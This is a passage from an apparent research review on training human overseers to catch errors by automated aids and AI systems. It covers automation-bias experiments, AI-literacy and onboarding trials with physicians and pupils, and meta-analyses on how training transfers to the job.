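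Overseers with little authority are less likely to believe that better performance leads to anything. If a manager routinely releases the payments a clerk has put on hold, the clerk gains nothing by getting better at spotting forgeries. Questionnaires can fail to detect low authority. The tutors rated their autonomy highly because they could decide how to do their reviews, but they had very little power over the assistant. An employer should ask overseers how much freedom they have in doing their work and how much power they have over the AI system.

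Overseers who expect to be blamed for errors they couldn't have prevented may learn mainly how to protect themselves, perhaps by referring every doubtful case to someone else or by keeping careful records of having followed the procedure. Training could make this worse, because a person with a certificate is easier to blame.

Before booking a course, an employer could ask its overseers what happened the last time they flagged something. If nobody can remember anything changing as a result, the employer should probably fix that before training them. A survey would not show how much this fix helps, because managers who support their overseers may also hire better ones. An employer with enough teams could measure the effect by giving a random half of them the power to hold a payment until someone has investigated it, then training all the teams and comparing how many deliberately planted failures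 each half catches.

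## Laboratory experiments on training people to monitor automation

Experiments can show more reliably than surveys whether training makes people check automation more carefully, because researchers decide who gets which training. In the most relevant experiments, Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that was occasionally wrong.

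### Errors of omission and commission

People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not alert them to it. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice from the aid. Suppose the invoice agent also flags suspicious invoices. A clerk makes an error of omission by letting a forged invoice through because the agent did not flag it. A clerk makes an error of commission by accepting new bank details because the agent reports having verified them, even though the request came from a stranger's email address.

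In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error among 80 students doing a simplified flying task. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told these students that the aid could fail but that their other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On average, they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%. Everyone with the aid had heard the warning, so the study can't show whether the warning helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent these errors. The aid was still worth having overall, because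 students with it responded correctly to 89 events, compared with 84 for the others.

### A simulation that records what people check

The Berlin simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft cabin in which automatic subsystems control conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and the aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The operator then decides whether to accept the diagnosis. Operators also have to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid takes time away from other work.

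The readings needed to check a diagnosis are hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its value for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis, so they could measure checking as the share of those readings that a person opened before ordering a repair. Someone who opened three of the four would score 0.75. They also counted how many readings people opened per minute between alarms. Low scores indicate complacency.

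This measure works even when the aid is right, so it is useful for a job with few serious errors. Without waiting for a forgery, an employer could use the agent's logs to find out how often a clerk opens the original request before approving new bank details.

### Training with false diagnoses and with missed faults

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) summarises the group's first training experiment before reporting a new one. In the first experiment, the researchers warned all 24 participants that the diagnostic aid might fail. Some participants also experienced false diagnoses during training. In the later test, this group checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only warned, though some complacency remained. They did not check the system any more often while the aid was silent.

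It is less clear whether the training prevented errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants in that experiment, or five people, followed a false diagnosis. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the same group.

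Bahner and her colleagues then tested the opposite case, in which the aid missed faults during training but correctly diagnosed the ones it found. They recruited 24 students and analysed data from 23. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid after being warned that it could fail. The aid missed two of the ten practice faults for one group and found all ten for the other. To make sure that the first group noticed the misses, the researchers had those students write down every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

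Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

In the two minutes before a fault, students who had experienced missed faults in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only received the warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the experienced students failed to respond before the situation became extremely critical, compared with 80% of the others. The difference is large, but the percentages apparently represent 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10.

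By the second missed fault, the gap between the two groups had almost closed, at 18% and 22%. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had from two misses in practice. An overseer can't count on learning this way. In the simulation, a missed fault eventually pushes the readings out of range, where the operator can see it, but a forged invoice may still look normal after the company has paid it.

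Experiencing missed faults did not make students check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check them. At the end, 74% of the students followed the false diagnosis, with roughly equal proportions in each group. Students who rejected it had checked earlier faults more thoroughly, opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who followed it.

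### Why experience of one failure may not help with another

The students seem to have judged each of the aid's functions separately, by how that function had performed, rather than becoming more suspicious of the whole aid after a failure. False diagnoses in training did not lead them to check more during quiet periods, and missed faults did not lead them to check diagnoses more.

This is sensible up to a point, because an aid that overlooks some faults may still be right about the ones it finds, and nobody has time to check everything. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to make such distinctions, since their trust should match the reliability of each function. However, they also mention a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function to another. The Berlin experiments had only about a dozen people in each group, so they could have missed a small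 spread of distrust.

In a similar experiment, people took a three-hour test a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow it when it misdiagnosed one, which suggests that the Berlin result was not due to chance.

Training for overseers should therefore include failures of every function they rely on. For the invoice clerk, that means both forged invoices that the agent doesn't flag and cases where it wrongly reports that everything is in order. But the Berlin researchers compared different functions rather than different mistakes by the same function, so their results can't show whether practice on forged invoices would help a clerk notice split payments.

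### A first and a second failure

The same simulation provides better evidence on whether a failure makes people less likely to follow false advice later. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students who had first shown that they could diagnose faults by hand. The researchers warned them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was false. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another false one at the end.

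At the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the false diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The difference was barely statistically significant. By the test the researchers used, it would not have been significant if a third student who had seen the aid fail had made the error.

The number of correct diagnoses before the false one made no detectable difference. This is a little surprising, since a long run of correct work ought to make people complacent. But 20 correct diagnoses in two hours is few compared with the thousands of correct payments a clerk might see between serious errors.

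An early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Over the same period, these students opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not experienced a failure. Someone relying on a trust questionnaire could have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off while the students were still checking carefully. Employers should therefore measure what overseers check as well as asking how much they trust the system.

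### Looking without seeing

Opening the right record doesn't guarantee that a person will take in what it shows. The 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues reports this experiment again, along with another in which 56 students worked either by hand or with one of three versions of the aid. Late in the session, the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and 18 of the 42 students using it followed the false diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

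Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who followed the false diagnosis spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not recall them correctly, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one had noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

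This limits what an employer can learn from logs. A clerk may open the supplier's record before every approval because the procedure requires it, but stop reading it after the first month. A supervisor can easily copy the researchers' remedy by occasionally asking, just after an approval, what the record showed. If the clerk can't answer, a lesson on which records to open will not help much.

People also skip checks that take effort. In the experiment with 56 students, those with an aid made 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest diagnoses but 91% for the most complex, which required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. The students whose aid carried out repairs were the most likely to skip those adjustments. Trainers should therefore look for quick checks, such as comparing a fly's left and right legs in the biology laboratory.

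### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a well-known review that Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The table compares the conclusion about automation bias with how often people followed false advice in these experiments.

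| Experiment | Preparation | Followed false advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Warning only | 65% of wrong instructions |
| First Berlin experiment | Warning; some people also experienced false diagnoses | 21% of people |
| Bahner and colleagues | Warning; about half also experienced missed faults | 74% of people |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | Warning only | 43% of those with an aid |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Warning only | 20% of people |
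| Reichenbach and colleagues | Warning and one earlier false diagnosis | 5% of people |

The review is right if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people followed false advice in every experiment. Warnings look particularly weak. But training still seems to make some difference, because experiencing a single relevant failure appears to have reduced the error rate from 20% to 5%. Only those two figures come from a comparison of randomly assigned groups within one experiment. The other rates also depend on the task, and they vary too much to estimate the rate in any real job.

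Manzey himself seems to have thought training had some use. In the 2012 article, he and his colleagues suggest that operators' training could include practical experience of failures.

Instructions may also help if they are specific enough. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that explaining simple features of the automation's algorithm appeared to substantially improve how well people and the automation performed together, but showing people how confident the automation was in each case did not. The experiment measured overall performance and not automation bias alone. Still, it suggests that telling a clerk "the agent often misreads faint scans" would be more useful than saying "the agent can make mistakes".

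Feedback may not be enough to keep people's trust accurate when a system's reliability changes. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* varied how reliable the automation was and gave people immediate feedback on their own performance. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. The Berlin results show that how much people trust automation can differ from how much they check it, so these people might still have checked appropriately. But an employer shouldn't assume that overseers will work out for themselves that a new release is worse than the old one.

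### Students, small groups and short sessions

Most of these experiments were too small to detect anything but large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of people who follow false advice, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. The largest Berlin comparison had 44. A course that halved this kind of error would be well worth buying, but these experiments would probably have missed its effect.

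The participants were also unusual in ways that probably helped them. They were engineering students who had learned to diagnose faults by hand only days earlier, so their skills were fresh. They knew researchers were watching, which makes their results closer to maximum than typical performance. In the experiment on missed faults, the aid failed on 3 of the 14 test faults, a rate more than a thousand times the clerk's. The readings also clearly contradicted the false diagnoses. An AI agent's records are seldom that clear, a problem that trials with large language models reproduce more closely.

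The other weakness is that the experiments had to reproduce within hours what automation does to people over months and years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge this and think they may have underestimated the loss of manual skill. In the experiment with 56 students, everyone did some of the work by hand at the beginning and end. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs became slightly worse at stabilising the system, while those with less automated aids improved. The decline appeared within a single day, which fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice.

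### Training methods that suit oversight

Of the methods that Salas and Cannon-Bowers review, event-based simulation is closest to what the Berlin researchers did. The trainer starts with an objective and plans events that require the relevant skill. The exercise must let the trainer measure what people do and give them feedback, both during the session and in a discussion afterwards.

The clerk's objective might be to detect a false report that the agent has verified new bank details. The trainer would place such a report among ordinary payments, record whether the clerk opens the original request, and then ask what the request contained. Randomly chosen payments would give the clerk almost no practice, because so few contain a serious error.

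The varied practice that Schmidt and Bjork recommended can mean changing the order of tasks, the versions people practise on, and the type and timing of feedback. In a 1996 study by Goettl and colleagues, people who alternated between algebra problems and tasks resembling video games learned and remembered more than people who did all of one and then all of the other. Salas and Cannon-Bowers suggest that the difficulty of varied practice helps by making people process information more deeply.

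An overseer's course could mix missed warnings, false advice and correct cases in the same session. If all the errors in a session are forged invoices, trainees know what to look for, which they won't at work. Trainers could also give feedback less often, perhaps by discussing results after every 20 cases instead of after each one. Trainees would still get the feedback they need, but they would first have to judge for themselves whether they were right, as they do on the job.

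Salas and Cannon-Bowers also describe research in which people practised the consistent parts of a complex decision task until those parts needed little thought, and then performed better. Such practice could free overseers to think about unusual cases, but they might also start opening records without taking them in, like the students who opened every reading. It seems safer to practise finding a record until it is automatic than to do the same with reading it.

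Stress-exposure training uses three phases to prepare people to work under pressure. Trainees first learn which pressures to expect and how these are likely to affect them. They then learn ways of acting and thinking that help them cope. Finally, they practise under gradually more realistic conditions. The clerk might begin with a suspicious payment and plenty of time, then face a deadline, and finally have a manager on the phone demanding to know why the money hasn't gone out.

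According to Salas and Cannon-Bowers, this training made people feel less stressed and perform better, even under unfamiliar pressures and on unfamiliar tasks. That would be valuable for overseers, who can't rehearse every emergency. Both had worked on some of the research they cite, so independent replication would be reassuring. The training is also better suited to the moment when an overseer intervenes than to the long wait beforehand, when boredom is more likely than stress to be the main problem.

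## Trials with current AI: does teaching people about AI help them catch its errors?

The false diagnoses in the Berlin experiments contradicted the instruments, so students could catch them by reading the instruments properly. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make errors that are harder to notice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that LLMs present made-up content in the same fluent, often confident language as everything else.

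Article 4 of the AI Act encourages courses in AI literacy. Researchers have begun to test whether such courses help people catch AI's errors, and the results so far are not very encouraging.

### Forty-four trained physicians

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had more AI training than most overseers are likely to get. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

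Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual reference sources and an optional ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. A random half of the physicians received the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

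Three other physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

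These averages understate the harm because half of the cases in the flawed group had no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, and all six cases were about equally hard, physicians got the first diagnosis right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was presumably even larger.

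### What the trial leaves open

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained people remain vulnerable to AI errors, but not whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, meaning the course gave no protection, or they might have lost 28, meaning it prevented half the harm. Distinguishing these possibilities would require four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without planted errors.

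In the abstract of his talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026) describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", although the comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice. He also credits AI-literacy training with a gain of 27.5 points in another of the team's trials, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. But everyone in that trial took the training first, and the researchers then gave a random half access to an LLM, so the gain came from giving trained physicians an LLM rather than from the training. LUMS reports average scores of 71% with GPT-4o and 43% without it.

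The course may still have been necessary for that gain. In an American trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). But the trials differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether the course was necessary.

If scores from the two Pakistani trials are comparable, physicians who received wrong AI advice in half the cases did far better (73%) than physicians with no AI (43%). A hospital might reasonably conclude that the tool is worth having, but the comparison is weak evidence about oversight, because people can benefit from a system overall and still miss its mistakes.

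### Is it AI, or any bad advice?

The result of the 2025 trial may have little to do with AI, because wrong information from any source can mislead people. A referral letter that names the wrong disease can also mislead a physician. The trial had no group that received the same wrong recommendations from a colleague or a textbook, so it can't show that the physicians deferred to the advice because it came from an AI system.

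This is a good reason to be careful about calling the result "automation bias". Employers need overseers to catch the error whatever made them miss it, but the cause matters for what a course should teach. If any plausible suggestion sways people, lessons on how LLMs work address the wrong cause, and it might be better to teach people to form their own view first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before judging the case themselves.

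Experience with the underlying work only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The two groups did about equally well without wrong advice, so they differed mostly in how well they resisted it.

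### How often untrained people follow wrong answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for how people do without any teaching. More than 420 laypeople answered questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, the reading of long texts and the detection of deception. On the 122 test questions where the AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time, and the model alone was right 37.7% of the time. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, they were right 38.3% of the time.

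Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions it got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller increase could easily be chance. The model got about 62% of these questions wrong, yet roughly two-thirds of the overall improvement came from the ones it got right.

This doesn't show how often people adopted wrong answers. Xu and colleagues may be a little quick to attribute the pattern to over-reliance, because the questions were hard enough that many people would have been wrong anyway. But their review of individual cases suggests that the AI's answers did hinder people. They fixed on the model's first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious tasks, they used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

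Other studies differ widely on how often people accept wrong AI answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* cites research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted them 80% of the time. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI misled quiz teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. That figure excludes questions the teams didn't already know, and it rose above 10% when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The teams had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them.

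Paying people to be accurate does not seem to solve the problem. The Next Web's article mainly describes an experiment in which the AI was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without AI. Motivation matters for overseers, but the paid participants presumably wanted the money and still followed bad advice.

### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

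The simplest way to teach people about AI is to explain it to them. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year high school pupils to a control group or a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones.

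The text did not significantly reduce how often pupils followed incorrect advice, and according to a University of Warwick summary of the study, it made them ignore more of the correct advice. In signal detection terms, they raised more false alarms without clearly catching more errors, so they would have been better off without the lesson.

Encouraging distrust has a similar problem. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI whose quality they lowered during the session. Their research centre, TRR 318, reports that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, even though scepticism should be most useful when an AI's advice is deteriorating.

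Teaching people to trust AI less may not help them resist a particular falsehood. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with "inoculation", a warning meant to prepare people to resist a misleading source. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI as a source of information, but AI-generated falsehoods influenced their reasoning as much as before. An employer who surveyed only their trust in AI afterward would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worked.

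Short lessons can change what people plan to ask an AI system. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask about higher-risk situations averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in the control group. Their intention to ask about lower-risk situations did not change, so the lessons made them more selective. But an overseer rarely gets to choose whether the AI system does the task, and instead has to judge work it has already done.

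### Teaching people where a system fails

More specific information is more likely to help. In process control, explaining a simple feature of the algorithm seemed to help, while showing the system's confidence did not. AI researchers call this kind of teaching onboarding. Before people start work, they learn which kinds of case the system handles well and which it handles badly.

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tested automated onboarding in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their software grouped cases where either the person or the AI tended to do better, then described each group in plain language. Onboarding people with these descriptions improved their accuracy on an image task. On multiple-choice questions from a wide range of subjects, people with AI help were right about 75% of the time with or without the onboarding.

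Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the accuracy of people's answers was the wrong thing to measure, because someone may realise that the AI will probably get a statistics question wrong and still be unable to answer it. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from Mozannar's study, and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

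For overseers this is arguably the better measure, since a clerk who suspects a payment can pass it to somebody else. But the study had no control group, used the same questions before and after the teaching, and tested only doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The teaching also made people worse at predicting failures on some topics. Their success rate fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, though it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. They seem to have applied the descriptions they were taught to questions that didn't fit them. A course that teaches weaknesses should therefore include cases that only look like examples of those weaknesses.

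Stringham and colleagues also propose two numbers for deciding whether a weakness is worth teaching. For a group of cases *G*:

- coverage = errors in *G* / all the system's errors
- error ratio = errors in *G* / correct results in *G*

High coverage means learning the pattern would help with many of the errors. A high error ratio means the pattern separates errors from correct work. The cutoff was an error ratio of 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three.

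The invoice clerk example shows how hard that cutoff is to meet when errors are rare. In the earlier example, 50,000 payments included about 1,000 genuine invoices with new bank details and 0.9 forged ones. The cue "new bank details" covers 90% of forgeries but has an error ratio of only 0.0009. Adding "and the request came from an unfamiliar address" reduces coverage to 72% and raises the error ratio to about 0.36. Even this well-chosen pair of cues falls short of the cutoff, though it would be well worth teaching because a forged invoice is so costly.

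Better AI systems may also leave trainers fewer error patterns to teach. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of problem that met the cutoff for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors. Only one type met it for the newer GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old, and this is only one set of problems. But if the trend continues, a growing share of errors will fit no pattern a trainer could describe in advance.

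### Practice with feedback

People who overestimate their own ability might ignore good advice or fail to check bad advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct this. In each of two rounds, 249 participants answered six logic questions, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answers. The AI was right on four of the six. Between the rounds, everyone answered four more questions, two of them with misleading advice. About half of them got feedback on these four, including an explanation of why any wrong choice was wrong.

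The tutorial had no significant effect on how well people did in the second round. He and colleagues think this is because it had opposite effects on two groups, which the average hides. Among people who had overestimated their score in the first round, accuracy in cases where they initially disagreed with the AI rose from 27% to 41%, though this narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for significance. Among those who had underestimated their score, accuracy in such cases fell from 68% to 44%. Perhaps they learned that they were better than they had thought and became too reluctant to take the AI's advice.

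Luck could also explain this pattern. People who underestimate their score did better than they expected, and some of them were just lucky. Their luck would not last into the second round, so their accuracy would tend to fall with or without a tutorial. Overestimators would tend to improve because some of them had been unlucky. The randomized comparison between people with and without feedback avoids this problem, and it found no effect. However, four questions are very little practice, so the result is no reason to give up on feedback.

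Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence either. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a later study in which ChatGPT users of every skill level overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more.

### A workshop with practice

The most promising result comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. It began with an explanation of how LLMs work and why fluent answers can be wrong, and a class discussion of common problems in LLM answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

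Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, and so did pupils who had not attended the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Nobody told the pupils that half of these prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
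| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Unlike the pupils who read Puppart and Aru's text, they did not become noticeably more likely to reject good material. They also scored higher on telling good prompts from poor ones (*d′* of 0.53, compared with 0.28), but the difference was not significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it. That would help overseers, since the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos often noticed an error but did not act on it.

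Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and thinking habits did not predict what they did. To check whether a course worked, employers should therefore give people cases to judge rather than a questionnaire.

The evidence has some weak points. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, and the least interested pupils may have been among them. The pupils also did not practise checking facts against an outside source, which is a large part of many overseers' work.

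### Help with the case in hand

After its 2025 result, Qazi's team gave physicians help while they were deciding, rather than a longer course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians, all of whom had AI training. They all saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

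The physicians with this help scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can show people which case to examine, which no course can do, but this test may overstate how well it works. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three other LLMs were not especially likely to make the same ones. When an LLM makes a mistake of its own, other LLMs may well share it, and the light would then be green. Overseers would still need to be able to find errors the light missed.

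### Which kinds of teaching have support

Salas and Cannon-Bowers reduced good instruction to information, demonstration, practice and feedback. The evidence that each helps people catch AI errors is uneven.

| Element | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Puppart and Aru; Peters and Scharlau | No better at catching errors, and sometimes worse overall |
| Information about specific weaknesses | *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*; Stringham and colleagues | Helped with images but not with questions; better predictions of failure, without a control group |
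| Demonstration | Only as part of larger packages | Unknown |
| Practice | Clerc and colleagues | Better judgments and more follow-up questions, but combined with information and not randomised |
| Feedback | He and colleagues | No overall effect after four questions |

Specific information also helped in a study by Chiang, cited by He and colleagues. A brief lesson on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the model in cases unlike its training data. Together, the trials suggest that an employer should spend most training time on practice with the actual system's errors and little on how AI works in general. The evidence for practice is still thin, and part of it comes from the older experiments in which people experienced an aid's failures.

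An employer also cannot assume that a sensible-looking course will do no harm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The interventions, which included explanations and other design changes as well as teaching, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about domain experts such as the hiring manager.

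Almost everyone in these trials judged one finished answer at a time, in a single session, soon after any teaching. They also met far more errors than an overseer would. The advice was wrong in half of Puppart and Aru's puzzles and a third of He's questions, compared with one serious error in 5,000 actions in the worked example. Someone who supervises an agent has to decide when to check its work as well as whether the work is right, and may have to stop the agent at the fortieth step because of an assumption it made at the third. The French pupils' task was the most similar to this, because they chose whether to accept an answer or keep questioning the chatbot, but each exchange lasted only minutes.

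## Meta-analyses: does training last when it is not used?

The trials with current AI mostly tested people soon after any teaching, but an overseer may need the skill a year later without having used it in between. No published study appears to have followed trained overseers of AI systems for that long. For other skills, researchers have run hundreds of studies, and meta-analyses have combined the results into common estimates.

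Research on transfer usually concerns jobs that give people plenty of chances to use their training, while research on skill decay follows people who have stopped using a skill. Both usually report effects as *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. (This is not the *d′* of signal detection theory.)

### How much of a course reaches the job

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, pooled 397 effects from 162 sources published between 1960 and 2000. They sorted the effects by whether researchers had measured trainees' reactions to the course, what they learned, how they behaved at work, or results for the organisation, such as productivity. The averages were almost identical, at 0.60, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.62. With an effect of that size, the average trained person does better than about 73% of untrained people.

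These averages come from different studies, so they don't show that everything people learn reaches the job. When Arthur and his colleagues looked only at studies that had measured both learning and behaviour, the effect fell from 0.66 for learning to 0.44 for behaviour. These 17 comparisons are more informative because both measures came from the same trainees on the same course. In five more comparisons, which also measured results, the effect fell from 2.20 for learning to 0.63 for behaviour.

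Arthur and colleagues consider the drop consistent with problems of transfer, a lack of opportunity to perform, and skill loss. Poor measurement could also explain some of it. Supervisors' ratings, a common measure of behaviour, are usually less reliable than a test, and unreliable measures make effects look smaller. If half the variation in the ratings were random error, a true effect of 0.66 would appear as about 0.47 even if trainees used everything they had learned.

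On average, researchers measured learning 26 days after training and behaviour 134 days after, yet the length of the delay had almost no correlation with the size of the effect (0.03). If skills faded in ordinary jobs as they do without use, effects should have been smaller after longer delays. Most likely, people kept practising by doing their jobs. The comparison mixes very different courses, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that employers shouldn't use evidence from ordinary jobs to predict how long oversight training will last.

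Only 22 of the 397 effects in the meta-analysis came from studies that reported doing a needs analysis, and more thorough analyses didn't reliably go with better training. Salas and Cannon-Bowers had complained about the lack of evidence two years earlier, and there was still too little to pool.

It has a little more evidence on training methods. For cognitive skills, which include most of what an overseer does, courses using simulators had an average effect on learning of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for lectures and 0.20 for discussions. Each average comes from 12 or fewer effects, and the studies taught different things, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods. Lectures also had a respectable effect of 0.71 on behaviour at work.

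### What predicts transfer

*Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) pooled 89 studies to find which trainees and workplaces show the most transfer. Cognitive ability was the strongest single predictor, according to *The transfer of training*. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a summary of this research for child welfare agencies, also lists conscientiousness, job involvement and a positive transfer climate as predictors. Age, gender, education and experience did not predict transfer.

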